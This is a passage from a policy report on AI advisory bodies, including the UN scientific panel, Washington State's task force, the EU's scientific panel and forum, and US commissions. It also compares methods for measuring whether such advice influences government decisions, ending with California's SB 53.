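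The UN General Assembly adopted these terms without a vote, according to its records. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office then reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. In February 2026, however, the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the appointments and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Ukraine, which abstained, objected to an expert nominated by Russia because of his reported links to a state-owned bank.

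The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first output, a preliminary report, on 1 July 2026, days before a meeting of governments in Geneva. It plans its first comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). On 21 September, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, it also released a brief on the attack (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Allowing the panel to issue thematic briefs therefore preserved some of what the advisory body had wanted from extra reports.

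Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the UN's scientific panel the "direct product" of the advisory body's recommendation. The connection is unusually clear, since the advisory body asked for such a panel and the UN created one. But the UN had neither body for almost 16 months, between the end of the advisory body's 12 months in October 2024 and the start of the panel's first term in February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* covered some of the same topics in the meantime.

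The agreement also weakened. No country forced a vote on the panel's terms in August 2025, yet six months later the country with most of the leading AI developers opposed the panel. A temporary body can help governments agree on a new institution, but it has usually dissolved by the time one of them changes its position.

The panel is not strictly permanent either. The terms of all 40 members end on 11 February 2029, and in the session that begins in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel. By then, its members will have published only one or two comprehensive reports.

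### Washington State's task force

In 2024, Washington State's legislature created a 19-member AI task force. Four members were legislators, one from each party in each chamber, and the others included a police chief, a union official, a computer scientist and a Microsoft executive, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. Over two years, the task force's eight subcommittees held more than 75 meetings and sent draft recommendations to over 300 people and organisations.

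At its last public meeting, on 24 April 2026, the task force voted to recommend a permanent advisory body on AI and emerging technology. It published its final report on 1 July. By then, legislators had enacted four of its eleven recommendations in whole or in part (Washington State Office of the Attorney General, 2026). One of the four was a set of rules for companion chatbots, which the task force did not formally recommend until the April meeting.

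The most detailed accounts of the debate are two machine-written meeting summaries, and both carry warnings that they may contain errors. According to Citizen Portal's *Task force backs a permanent advisory body to monitor AI* (2026), members wanted the new body to do research for legislators and understaffed agencies. Most preferred an advisory body to an oversight agency. Some pointed out that the state's technology agency already did related work, and many worried about funding. They considered several possible hosts, including the attorney general's office and the commerce department.

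Citizen Portal's *AI task force backs standing advisory body* (2026) reports that 15 members voted for the permanent body. At the same meeting, the task force voted 9 to 8 against giving unions six months' notice of major changes involving generative AI, and 12 to 3 against stronger bargaining rights for public employees on the adoption of AI. A member of the public complained that the task force had already weakened the new body by making it advisory.

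If these figures are right, the members found it much easier to agree on more advice than on rules for employers. This counts against the idea that a temporary body settles the political questions and leaves its successor to maintain the knowledge, because the successor would inherit some of the disputes too. Supporters could reply that two years of meetings had at least shown where people disagreed, so researchers could look for evidence on those points, such as how much a notice period would cost.

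The legislature would still have to create the body. No bill to do so existed in August 2026, according to *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (Brewer, 2026), an update by a trade association's lobbyist. The task force had finished by then, so any bill would depend on former members or other legislators taking up the idea.

### A science adviser for Congress

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology went further and wrote the bill itself. Congress created the commission in its defence act for 2022. It published its main report in April 2025, then kept working on legislation instead of dissolving.

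Under its draft Tech CONNECT Act, the Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore, its second-highest officer, would choose the proposed science adviser from six candidates, three from the Congressional Research Service and three from the GAO's technology team. The adviser would serve a renewable five-year term. The deputy would have to come from the agency that did not supply the adviser.

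These rules would bring experience from both agencies into the new office. However, either chamber could dismiss the adviser by resolution, so a party that controlled the House or the Senate could do it alone. The draft requires Congress to choose the adviser without regard to party, but it does not include a bipartisan board like the OTA's.

Under NSCEB's draft, any member or committee of Congress could ask the adviser's office for an assessment. The office would also help committees recruit their own technology advisers and could lend them staff. Heads of federal agencies would have to give it any information it requested, unless the law prohibited this. It could not compel companies to do the same, though leaders of the technology industry would contribute to its monthly briefings. Congress would therefore still hear regularly from firms with a stake in its decisions, but its own experts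 would be there to question them.

The draft does not transfer the biotechnology commission's records or staff to the adviser's office, which would cover all of science and technology. Congress could send the office questions after a commission had finished, but the office might have no one who knew how that commission had reached its conclusions. A short clause requiring future commissions to deposit their evidence with the office would help.

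### The EU's forum and panel

The European Union has divided the work between two concurrent bodies. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a much larger advisory forum to help enforce the AI Act. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes their tasks. The panel focuses on general-purpose models, including how to evaluate them and which ones pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks that could spread widely. The forum advises on a broader range of problems with applying the Act, including technical standards.

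The forum has 174 members from companies, universities and civil society, selected from more than 700 applications (FRA, 2026). FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, is one of five permanent members, along with the EU's cybersecurity agency and three standards organisations. A forum of this size can tell the Commission how a rule affects a start-up, a hospital supplier or a consumer group. It would struggle to decide whether a particular frontier model was dangerous, and its industry members might have a stake in the answer.

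The panel can start a process that may lead to action against a developer. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model. Even without an alert, the panel can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

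This gives the panel a route to confidential information that the German Ethics Council and the Bundestag's study commissions do not have. But the Commission decides whether to use these powers, and it does not have to open an investigation when the panel sends an alert. The arrangement is also new. The Commission says it appointed both groups two months before the AI Office and national authorities were to begin enforcing the Act on 2 August.

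The Act sets no end date for either group, but their members serve only two years. Unless the Commission reappoints some of them, all 60 panel members could leave together in 2028. The UN panel has the same problem with its three-year terms. In both cases, permanent officials will probably have to preserve much of the knowledge, as the office of the German Ethics Council does. Adopting overlapping terms like the German council's would be an easy improvement.

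### Making governments answer

A commission's successor can also check what the government did with the commission's report, which the commission itself cannot do. Checking is easier if the government has a duty to respond.

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 created a standing committee to advise on carbon budgets, which are legal limits on emissions over five years. If ministers set a budget at a different level than the committee recommended, they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament every summer on the country's progress, and the government must respond by mid-October. The next year, the same committee can compare what ministers promised with what happened.

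A similar law on frontier AI could require ministers to explain why they rejected a panel's advice on which models need outside testing. Parliament would at least learn whether the ministers disagreed with the panel about the danger, the cost or the effect on competition. Comparing promises with results would be harder than in climate policy, because countries measure their emissions every year but have no comparable figure for the risk from AI.

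In the United States, when the GAO makes a recommendation to a federal agency, the agency's head must tell Congress in writing within 180 days what the agency has done about it. The agency does not have to accept the recommendation, but Astrachan and colleagues argue that these mandatory responses, together with the GAO's reputation, give its recommendations real influence.

However, the GAO's technology assessments usually set out policy options instead of making recommendations, so agencies have no duty to reply. Legislators could extend the duty by requiring the responsible agency to state which option it prefers and why. The GAO could then stay neutral among the options, and the agency would still have to respond.

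A government's duty to respond to recommendations can also become routine. Officials learn to write that they accept a recommendation "in principle" or are keeping it under review, and advisers may soften their proposals to get them accepted. A law could reduce this by requiring a separate answer to each recommendation, with a date for any action the government promises. A temporary commission would dissolve before most of those dates, so its successor or a parliamentary committee would need to check whether the government had acted.

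### Duplication, cost and diluted responsibility

Critics of combined systems can argue that governments already have plenty of advisers. British officials and advisers complained to Pykett and colleagues that there were too many ethics bodies, and Washington's task force heard that its proposal might overlap with the work of the state's technology agency. If Congress passed every proposal now before it or in draft, it could have a revived technology assessment office, a stronger GAO team and a science adviser, as well as the existing Congressional Research Service, all briefing members on AI.

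Some overlap is useful, because two groups that examine the same claim independently may catch each other's mistakes. The benefit is smaller if they rely on the same papers and experts. Yoshua Bengio, for example, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. Before creating a permanent body, legislators could ask which recurring question nobody else answers. If an existing office could answer it with three more specialists, hiring them would be simpler than founding a new institution.

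Cost is a fair objection to a second body, though the sums are small compared with the cost of frontier AI. The greater danger is that a legislature creates a permanent body and then underfunds it. The UN panel has 40 volunteer experts and whatever staff the Secretariat can spare. If it comes to rely on donations from AI companies, disclosure will let readers see who paid, but the panel will still lose the money if a company withdraws it after an unwelcome finding.

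Not every commission needs a permanent successor. If a government wants to know why one safety test failed, a single report may be enough. A permanent body is better value when the same question will come up with each new model.

The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. With two bodies, each can leave an unpopular question to the other, and a minister can postpone a decision until both have reported. If they disagree, the minister can pick the more convenient answer. The EU's arrangement carries some of this risk because the forum also includes specialists in general-purpose models. A developer that disliked the panel's view of its model could look for support in the forum.

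Legislators can limit the problem by making one body responsible for each question and setting a date by which the minister must decide, even if some reports have not arrived. In the EU, the Commission could rely mainly on the panel for advice on whether a model is dangerous and on the forum for advice on how a rule would work in practice. The Commission would still have to decide what to do about the model and would be responsible for that decision.

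## How influence on decisions is measured

Nobody can observe what a government would have done without advice, so researchers and advisory bodies rely on indirect evidence to judge whether the advice changed a decision. Their conclusions depend heavily on which evidence they choose and what they count as influence.

### Three kinds of influence

Researchers who measure influence usually start with the work of Carol Weiss, who began writing in the 1970s about how officials use social research. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) summarises her categories of research use and later additions to them.

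Direct influence, which Weiss called "instrumental" use, means that advice leads to an identifiable decision, law or budget line. The US census is a clear case, because a formula turns its results into seats in Congress. The National Research Council regards such cases as uncommon. It adds that programmes with proven results received less than 0.2 per cent of America's non-military discretionary spending in 2011. That figure covers only one pilot scheme for linking money to evidence, so it is a poor measure of how advice in general influences decisions.

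Conceptual influence changes how decision-makers understand a problem, without leading to an identifiable decision. After reading a report, an official who thought of AI risk mainly as biased software might start asking what a model can do before it is released. Five years later, the official might help write a law, having forgotten the report. Weiss wrote in 1977 that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find a solution. Conaway thinks this kind of use is probably far more common than the direct kind. Weiss warned that it might also lead to "endarkenment", because ideas that spread this way can be oversimplified or wrong.

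Symbolic use means citing or commissioning advice to justify a decision already made, or to postpone one. Weiss's related category of "tactical" use covers calling on research to support or attack a proposal. Other scholars added the collection of information that nobody intends to take seriously. The National Research Council sees some benefit even in symbolic use, because opponents find it harder to ignore an argument that rests on evidence. Critics can also quote a commission's report against a minister who cited it only for political cover.

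In practice the three kinds overlap. A minister may commission a report to gain time and then learn something from it. According to the National Research Council, even people who use research probably cannot say exactly how they used it.

Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the common assumption that a single decision-maker has a question, looks for evidence, weighs it and applies it. Anyone who expects influence to follow that sequence will miss most conceptual influence.

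### The TAMI classification

Between about 2002 and 2004, technology assessment offices and research institutes from nine European countries tried to describe the effects of their own work in an EU-funded project called TAMI ("Technology Assessment in Europe; between Method and Impact"). A German research institute published the results (Europäische Akademie, 2004).

TAMI defines impact as any change in what the relevant people know, think or do about a technological issue. It distinguishes impact from "success", which depends on the observer's expectations, and from "resonance", which is any visible reaction. For an advisory office, surviving a budget round is a success and newspaper coverage is resonance, but neither shows that anyone's knowledge, opinions or actions have changed.

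The classification combines three kinds of change with three aspects of an issue. This gives nine types of impact, which TAMI divides into 21 roles.

| Aspect of the issue | Raising knowledge | Forming opinions | Prompting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and science | Politicians learn what the technical options are and what might follow from them | The issue enters political or public debate | A ministry starts a research programme or changes its aims |
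| Society | Politicians learn who is in conflict and why | Opponents reconsider their positions or start talking | The government brings new groups into its decisions |
| Policy | Politicians learn how well existing policies work | The debate covers more options and points of view | Parliament rules out an option or passes a law |

Suppose an office reports that a threshold based on training compute misses some capable models. A committee that learns this from the report gains knowledge about the technology. If its members start raising the problem in debates, the report has also helped set the agenda. If parliament then rewrites the threshold, the effect belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. These effects don't have to occur in that order, since discussions at the start of a project can change somebody's mind.

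The column on action covers direct influence, while the other two mostly describe conceptual influence. The table has no category for symbolic use, some of which could be mistaken for action. For example, TAMI counts a decision to study a problem further as an action, but also notes that further study can let policymakers postpone a decision. An evaluator who followed the table literally could therefore record a delaying tactic as an achievement.

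The classification's designers also had an interest in a broad definition of impact, under which almost any competent report has some effect. But they were right that counting only new laws would ignore most of what an assessment office is for. Hennen, Bellucci and colleagues (2004) wrote their chapter on impact to clarify what offices can realistically expect to achieve, not to set detailed criteria for evaluations.

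Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez (2003), in *Shaping the impact*, applied the classification to a small number of European parliamentary offices, using questionnaires and interviews with their heads. They found the most effects on knowledge and the fewest on action. This finding is more believable because the heads were judging their own work, and their bias would normally lead them to overstate effects on action.

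### Counting adopted recommendations

The simplest method is to list a body's recommendations, wait a few years and count how many match government policy. This can detect direct influence, but a match shows only that the government and the advisers reached the same conclusion.

If a commission on AI makes 100 recommendations and 45 of them match government policy three years later, it might claim a success rate of 45 per cent. But if the ministry had planned 20 of those 45 before the commission first met, and another advisory body had also proposed 10 of the others, only 15 came from the commission alone. Its credit therefore lies between 15 and 45 per cent.

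Where the commission's rate falls in this range depends on how one counts the other 30 proposals. Ministries often drop their plans, and the commission's support may have saved some of the 20 measures that the ministry had already planned. Two bodies that propose the same measure may persuade a minister whom neither would have persuaded alone. If the commission gets half the credit for the 10 shared proposals and none for the 20 planned ones, its rate is 20 per cent. Even the lowest figure is too high if the ministry would have thought of some of the remaining 15 by itself.

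The rate also depends on how the commission numbers its proposals, even if the government does exactly the same things. Suppose another commission makes ten recommendations and the government adopts four, a rate of 40 per cent. One of the four asks the government to make developers report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish test results. Listing these separately would have raised the rate to six out of 12, or 50 per cent. Splitting a rejected recommendation into three instead would have lowered it to four out of 12, or 33 per cent.

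Partial adoption also complicates measurement. Washington State's task force, for example, gave one total for recommendations that legislators had enacted "in whole or in part", and a stricter count might be lower. A simple tally also gives a new reporting form the same weight as a new law on liability. A body could therefore score well by recommending only minor changes or measures the government already planned to take.

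Matching recommendations to new policies tends to miss harm that advice prevented. If a commission's evidence persuades a minister to abandon a bad bill, there may be no new policy to match.

### Citations, and why laws seldom reveal their sources

Laws seldom name the reports behind them, which makes advice harder to trace. The TAB and STOA, the European Parliament's assessment body, both give this as a reason they cannot measure their influence directly. Their statements appear in the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, last updated in January 2017, in which the offices in EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment offices, describe their own impact.

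A law mainly sets out what people must or may do, so its text contains little about where its ideas came from. Before it passes, an official may summarise a report for a minister, a committee may change the proposal, and parties may trade parts of it for votes, so the final wording may owe something to a dozen sources. Politicians also have little reason to share the credit for a popular measure.

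Even a law that names an advisory body may not be based on its advice. Several French laws mention parliament's assessment office because they require somebody to keep it informed or give it a seat on a board. These mentions show that the office has standing, but not whether anybody accepted its conclusions.

Parliamentary papers are more useful than laws for tracing influence, because committee reports and debates often name their sources. Sweden's parliament reports that members often cite its technology assessments in both. A citation proves that somebody knew of a report and thought it worth mentioning, but not that the report changed their mind. The political scientist William Gormley, whom the National Research Council quotes, thinks officials who use scientific information are more likely to be justifying an opinion they already hold than adopting a new one. Searching for citations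 also misses members who changed position after reading a report but never mentioned it.

The TAB counts how often parliament discusses its reports, and says that a growing number of committees have put them on their agendas. The research committee has to approve every TAB report, so its discussions are weak evidence of interest. Discussions in other committees are stronger evidence, because those committees choose to spend time on a report.

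### Surveys and demand

Surveys can establish whether legislators know an office, read its work and trust it. According to EPTA, Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) reports that over 80 per cent of 50 parliamentarians surveyed in 2009 had used its briefing notes more than once in the previous year. Even if the 50 were a random sample, the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. People who like the notes may also be more willing to answer questions about them. "Using" a note can mean anything from changing a vote because of it to taking a statistic from it for a speech.

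STOA's 2014 survey covered a sample of parliamentary staff and the 15 members of the European Parliament who then sat on STOA's own panel. The members strongly agreed that they needed impartial scientific information, and the survey found that STOA was a credible source of it. Because the members oversaw STOA's work, they were unlikely to say otherwise. The survey's criticisms are more informative. It found that STOA should improve its information and formats, and promote itself better to members outside the panel.

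A survey could measure influence better by asking legislators to name something they changed their minds about and say what caused the change. Some would credit the wrong source, but the answers would be specific enough to check.

Demand for an office's publications is another indicator. EPTA reports that around 220 members of the House of Commons and 170 members of the House of Lords had signed up to receive all of POST's notes, along with 44 MPs' researchers and 160 other parliamentary staff. The notes usually made up about a third of all downloads from the British Parliament's website. These figures show that the notes reach people, including many outside Parliament, but some subscribers may never open them.

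The TAB points to requests for its studies. In one round, members of the Bundestag proposed close to 70 topics for 12 places. Proposing a study takes more effort than signing up for a newsletter, so proposals are better evidence than sign-ups that politicians value the office, but they are still poor evidence that politicians follow its findings. A party might want a study to embarrass a minister or justify a delay. Recent rounds have drawn fewer proposals, but this does not show that the TAB has lost influence.

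Some indicators don't measure influence on decisions. Austria's Institute of Technology Assessment reports its academic publications, conference talks and research grants, and admits that political impact is harder to measure. Norway's Board of Technology reports that almost a million pupils around the world have used its teaching material on privacy. This may have changed what many young people know about the internet, but a count of new laws would not include that effect.

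### Reconstructing a decision

Researchers can also start with a decision and work backwards. They collect drafts, minutes and letters, put them in order, and interview the people involved about which options they considered and when they changed their minds. For the OTA's study of explosives, for example, a researcher could check whether members of Congress relied less on the manufacturers' claims after the report came out, and ask those who had changed their position why.

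This is the best way to find conceptual influence, because an interviewee can describe a change in thinking that left no trace in a law. It can also expose symbolic use if a dated memo shows that a minister had decided before appointing the experts.

However, memories fade, and people tend to remember their own part as larger than it was. Former advisers want to believe that they mattered, while politicians may prefer to say that they reached their decisions on their own. Even honest interviewees may be unable to say clearly how much influence the advice had. Interviewees told Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez that it was very difficult to attribute a law on genetically modified food to an earlier Danish project on food and genes, although the project had sparked the political debate that led to the law.

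The method is also slow, so researchers can reconstruct only a few decisions. They tend to pick famous ones, and a body that looks influential in those cases may have had no effect in many others.

### Comparing many commissions

A researcher can correct for this by listing every commission of a certain kind over several decades, recording how each was set up and what happened to its proposals, and looking for patterns. One study of US commissions takes this approach. Such a comparison can show whether commissions with a narrow task or members from both parties have more of their advice adopted, which no single case can establish.

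If commissions with narrow tasks succeed more often, the narrow task may not be the cause. Governments may assign narrow tasks when they already intend to act, and the commission would then look influential whatever it wrote. Researchers also have to reduce complicated outcomes to a few categories, such as "adopted" or "not adopted", which raises the same problems as counting recommendations. They mostly miss conceptual influence, because they cannot conduct detailed interviews about every commission.

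### Which bodies each method favours

The choice of method can determine which kind of body appears most influential. For example, a count of adopted recommendations leaves out any report that only sets out options, such as the OTA's on explosives, even if the report decided the vote.

| Method | Tends to favour | Tends to undervalue |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted recommendations | Expert commissions with specific proposals or draft laws | Technology assessment offices that set out options |
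| Citations in parliamentary papers | Offices and study commissions close to parliament | Commissions that advise a minister |
| Surveys of legislators | Permanent offices that brief members regularly | Commissions that dissolved years ago |
| Demand for studies | Offices that work on request | Ethics councils that choose their own topics |
| Reconstructed decisions | Bodies involved in recent, well-documented disputes | Bodies whose ideas spread slowly through many people |
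| Comparison of many cases | Temporary commissions, which are numerous and have a clear end | Permanent councils, of which a country may have only one or two |

The same problem arises when comparing bodies of the same kind. A survey of legislators would probably make assessment offices that work mainly for parliament look more influential, while a count of newspaper articles would favour offices that also organise public debate. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez think the latter are better placed to build support outside parliament.

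### A fair minimum test

TAMI suggests judging a project by the roles it was meant to play. An evaluator would list those roles, adjust expectations to the circumstances and choose indicators for each. Some would be "hard", such as official proceedings or media coverage, and others "soft", such as interviews. This is fairer than holding every body to the standard of new laws, but a body that sets its own goals can set easy ones. An evaluator should take the goals from the mandate where possible, and then apply the same five checks to every body:

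1. Before the body reports, write down what the government already plans to do and which options it is considering.
2. Afterwards, examine all the body's recommendations and main findings, or a random sample of them, instead of successes that the body has picked.
3. For each claim of influence, name a change and a date. For direct influence this would be a decision, law or budget line. For conceptual influence it could be a new question in committee hearings or a new definition in a ministry's drafts.
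4. Look for other explanations, such as a second advisory body, an accident or a change of government.
5. Find a document that supports the claim, or a witness who gains nothing by giving the body credit.

In the invented example of 100 recommendations, the 20 measures the ministry had already planned would fail the fourth check unless evidence, such as a memo, showed that the ministry had been about to drop them. The 10 shared proposals would count as joint influence if the evidence supported it.

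An evaluator who suspects symbolic use should also ask whether the minister had decided before requesting the advice, and whether different advice would have changed anything. Both are hard to prove, but it is a strong sign of symbolic use when a minister praises a report and ignores every recommendation that costs money.

The evaluator also has to allow enough time, because a law may follow a report within months, but a change in how officials think about a problem can take years to show. An early evaluation will therefore make expert commissions look better than ethics councils, so it is worth repeating later.

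The first check takes little work if somebody does it on time, but years later it may be impossible because the officials have left their posts and nobody can say which plans came before the report.

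## Which bodies have changed decisions

The most thorough comparison of temporary commissions is Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), which examines all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. Nobody seems to have done the same for permanent councils or assessment offices, so most of the evidence on them comes from single cases.

### Fifty-one American commissions

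Tama counted a body as a commission if it was temporary, could only advise, had to report within four years and had at least two members, one of them a private citizen. He measured influence by checking whether the government adopted each commission's main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commission members, staff and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's impact from one (none) to five (very large). *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012) discusses both measures in three reviews of Tama's book, with a reply from Tama.

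The median rating was 2.95, so people who knew the typical commission thought it had a moderate effect. Ratings ranged from 1.33, for a commission that reported in 1992 on the assignment of women in the armed forces, to 4.61, for the 9/11 Commission.

Commissions tended to have more influence if they followed a crisis, if the executive branch rather than Congress set them up, or if they had a narrow mandate. Tama explains this mostly by politics. After a disaster, politicians feel pressure to change something but often can't agree on what. A unanimous report by respected people from both parties gives them a proposal to unite behind, and for this purpose the members' political standing matters more than their technical knowledge. Executive commissions usually start sooner and have members with fewer ideological differences, so they can report before the pressure fades. Commissions with a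 narrow mandate have fewer interest groups to satisfy.

Members' work after publication also matters. Harold Brown, who helped lead a commission on the intelligence agencies in 1995–96, told Tama that Congress acts only under sustained pressure and media attention, and admitted that his commission had not made "a big push". Members of the 9/11 Commission used private money to keep lobbying after it had closed. That commission ranked first even though it lacked two of Tama's three advantages, because Congress had created it and given it a broad mandate.

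### Adoption is a modest standard

Tama counts a commission as influential if the government enacts its proposals, even if nobody carries them out properly. He argues that most commissions have dissolved by that stage and cannot affect how their proposals are carried out. Amy Zegart, another political scientist, applied a stricter test to the proposals that twelve commissions and task forces on intelligence and counterterrorism made between 1991 and the attacks of September 2001, and found that agencies had done little to carry them out. Tama replies that the period also matters, because the 1990s had no crisis big enough to force reform on the intelligence agencies.

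Congress adopted the 9/11 Commission's best-known proposal, a director of national intelligence, but gave the director little power over budgets and staff after the Defense Department complained. The commission's proposals also led to a privacy and civil liberties oversight board, which Glenn Hastedt, one of the reviewers, describes as virtually invisible under two presidents. Recommendations on frontier AI could also be adopted with little effect. If a law required developers to report incidents, a researcher would count it as an adopted recommendation even if the agency receiving the reports had no staff to read them.

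The ratings also have weaknesses. Tama had two to twenty interviews per commission, with a median of six. If a commission had only two raters, its average would rise by a whole point if one of them chose four instead of two. Loch Johnson, a reviewer who had worked for the intelligence commission of 1995–96, complains that it scored 2.78, while a terrorism commission that reported in 2000 scored 3.08. Yet a year and a half later the government had adopted none of the terrorism commission's main recommendations, and Johnson thinks his own commission brought about many quiet improvements inside the agencies. Johnson is defending his own work, but some of the people who gave Tama ratings were also defending theirs.

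Tama answers that the officials he interviewed knew about such quiet changes and would have taken them into account. He has since published his data, extended to January 2009, in *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama 2013), so other researchers can check the results.

Whether a commission seems to have succeeded can also depend on when it is judged. In early 2001 the Hart–Rudman Commission on national security proposed an agency for homeland security, but few people paid attention. After the attacks that September, Senator Joseph Lieberman took up the idea, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. An evaluator would have called the commission a failure in August 2001 and a success by the end of 2002.

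Tama concedes that other people had already proposed most of what commissions recommend. The idea of a national intelligence director, for example, goes back at least to 1971. He thinks commissions still matter because they give an old idea a "veneer of bipartisan credibility", which can be enough to get it through Congress. Counting only a commission's original ideas would miss this influence.

Tama calls the record of commissions "decidedly mixed" in *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*, a Good Authority article written soon after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Politicians dismissed the advice of President Johnson's commission on violence in American cities, and President Obama's commission on the national debt won little support from either party.

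### The Bundestag's AI commission

The Bundestag's AI commission had none of the three advantages Tama identifies. Parliament created it, its subject was very broad and no crisis had preceded it. It tried to be useful early by publishing preliminary results from three project groups in December 2019.

In March 2020 the Greens, then in opposition, asked the German government what it had done with the AI commission's recommendations. In *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, Christmann, Gehring and colleagues put 30 questions to the government, asking which recommendations it considered urgent, which it rejected and which existing projects already matched them. The answers would have been very useful for later separating the commission's influence from the government's own plans.

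The German government grouped the first 25 questions together and answered none of them individually. In its reply, *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), it said that it did not base its actions on interim reports or assess them publicly, because doing so would pre-empt the final report, the Bundestag's debate on it and the government's own revision of its AI strategy.

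The government said in the same reply that it intended to complete the revised strategy in the first half of 2020, while the commission was due to report after the summer break. It is reasonable to let a parliamentary commission finish before discussing its interim results, but on that timetable the final report would have come too late to use. The government also said that all available reports by relevant commissions were feeding into the revision, so the interim results may have had some influence, but it provided no way to check this.

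The revision of the strategy took longer than planned. The cabinet adopted it on 2 December 2020, five weeks after the commission had handed over its 800-page report, which left little time to change anything important. The biggest change was an increase in planned AI spending from three to five billion euros by 2025, which the governing parties had agreed in June as part of a pandemic stimulus package.

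Later laws match several of the commission's recommendations, but each has another plausible explanation:

- The commission wanted special requirements only for high-risk applications, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on high-risk systems. However, the European Commission had already proposed this approach in a white paper of February 2020.
- The commission's group on work wanted employees' representatives to have a say from the planning stage. Since 2021, German employers have had to inform works councils when they plan to use AI, and a works council that has to assess an AI system can call in an expert. But the government had promised to protect employees' say over AI in its first strategy, in 2018.
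- The economy group wanted regulatory sandboxes, which the AI Act requires member states to provide. Germany's economics ministry already had a strategy for them before the group first met.

The commission may have made some of these three measures easier to pass, because members from every party had discussed them for two years, but it is not clear that any of them would have failed without it.

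There is better evidence that Germany's Data Ethics Commission influenced decisions. The European Commission's white paper refers to the five-level risk scale that the German experts had published four months earlier, so officials in Brussels knew about the proposal while they were working on the rules. The AI Act has fewer levels, and the officials had other advisers, so the German scale was probably one influence among several. Still, this smaller and faster commission published early enough for officials to use its work.

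### An earlier commission on the internet

The Greens wrote that, as far as they knew, the government had never taken up the recommendations of the Bundestag's commission on "Internet and Digital Society", which worked from 2010 to 2013. They thought this partly explained years of standstill in digital policy. They were an opposition party making a case against the government, and they did not list the recommendations or say what had happened to each. The government did not address the claim in its reply.

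The Bundestag's commission on internet and digital society produced twelve long reports on subjects from copyright to consumer protection. Checking what became of all its recommendations would be a large project, but one is easy to trace. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (2013), the commission's chair, Axel Fischer, called a permanent parliamentary committee on internet and digital society one of the commission's most important results. After the 2013 election, the Bundestag set up a committee on the "digital agenda" in February 2014.

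Parliament adopted part of the commission's advice when it created the new committee. This does not disprove the Greens' claim, which was about the government. A parliament can create a committee by itself, just as the Bundestag could pass a law to create the foundation on the East German dictatorship. Study commissions may have their clearest effects on decisions like these, where their own members and colleagues have the votes. Most decisions about frontier AI also need ministries, EU institutions or companies to act.

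### What Congress took from its AI commission

Tama would also have considered the US National Security Commission on AI unpromising, because Congress gave it a broad task and no crisis had prompted it. Its one advantage over the German commission was that Congress could enact its proposals through the annual defence bill. How much the commission achieved depends on what counts as adoption, as five of its better-known proposals illustrate.

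| Proposal | What Congress did | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A high-level steering committee on new technology for the military and intelligence agencies | Allowed the defence secretary to set one up, without requiring it | Few obvious ones |
| A national resource to give researchers computing power and data | Created a task force in the defence act for 2021 to plan it | Stanford and other universities were campaigning for a similar resource |
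| A 40 per cent tax credit for building chip factories | Passed a 25 per cent credit in 2022 | A bill of June 2020 had already proposed 40 per cent, and a worldwide chip shortage followed |
| A federal academy to train digital specialists for government | Did not create one | – |
| $32 billion a year for non-military AI research by 2026 | Provided far less | – |

Former members of the commission could fairly count the first three proposals as successes, since Congress acted on all of them. A strict outsider might count none, because Congress weakened the first and third and only began work on the second, which other people were also demanding. Neither count gives the commission's overall success rate, because the five proposals are not a random sample of its recommendations.

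A commission's own count of the decisions it changed deserves particular caution because its staff know which clauses they drafted but are less likely to notice who else lobbied for those clauses. However, the staff also know about private meetings that an outsider cannot reconstruct.

The defence bill seems to have been a large part of the explanation. The bill that Congress passed over President Trump's veto at the start of 2021 also enacted 25 recommendations from a cybersecurity commission, according to Good Authority. This was another congressional commission that had not followed a single great disaster. Tama's three advantages therefore describe a tendency, and a commission without them can do well if there is a bill that Congress must pass every year. Most civilian AI policy has no equivalent bill.

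### From California's report to SB 53

California offers the clearest example of an advisory report leading to a law on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a working group for advice, and three months after it published its final report, he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Assessing the group's influence fairly therefore requires comparing its report with both bills.

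| What the group advised | What SB 53 contains | What SB 1047 had contained |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers publish more about safety | Large developers publish a safety framework; all frontier developers publish a report with each new model | A published safety protocol |
| Create a system for reporting incidents | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reports within 72 hours |
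| Protect whistleblowers | Employees who work on the most serious risks have protection; large developers must offer an anonymous channel | Protection for whistleblowers |
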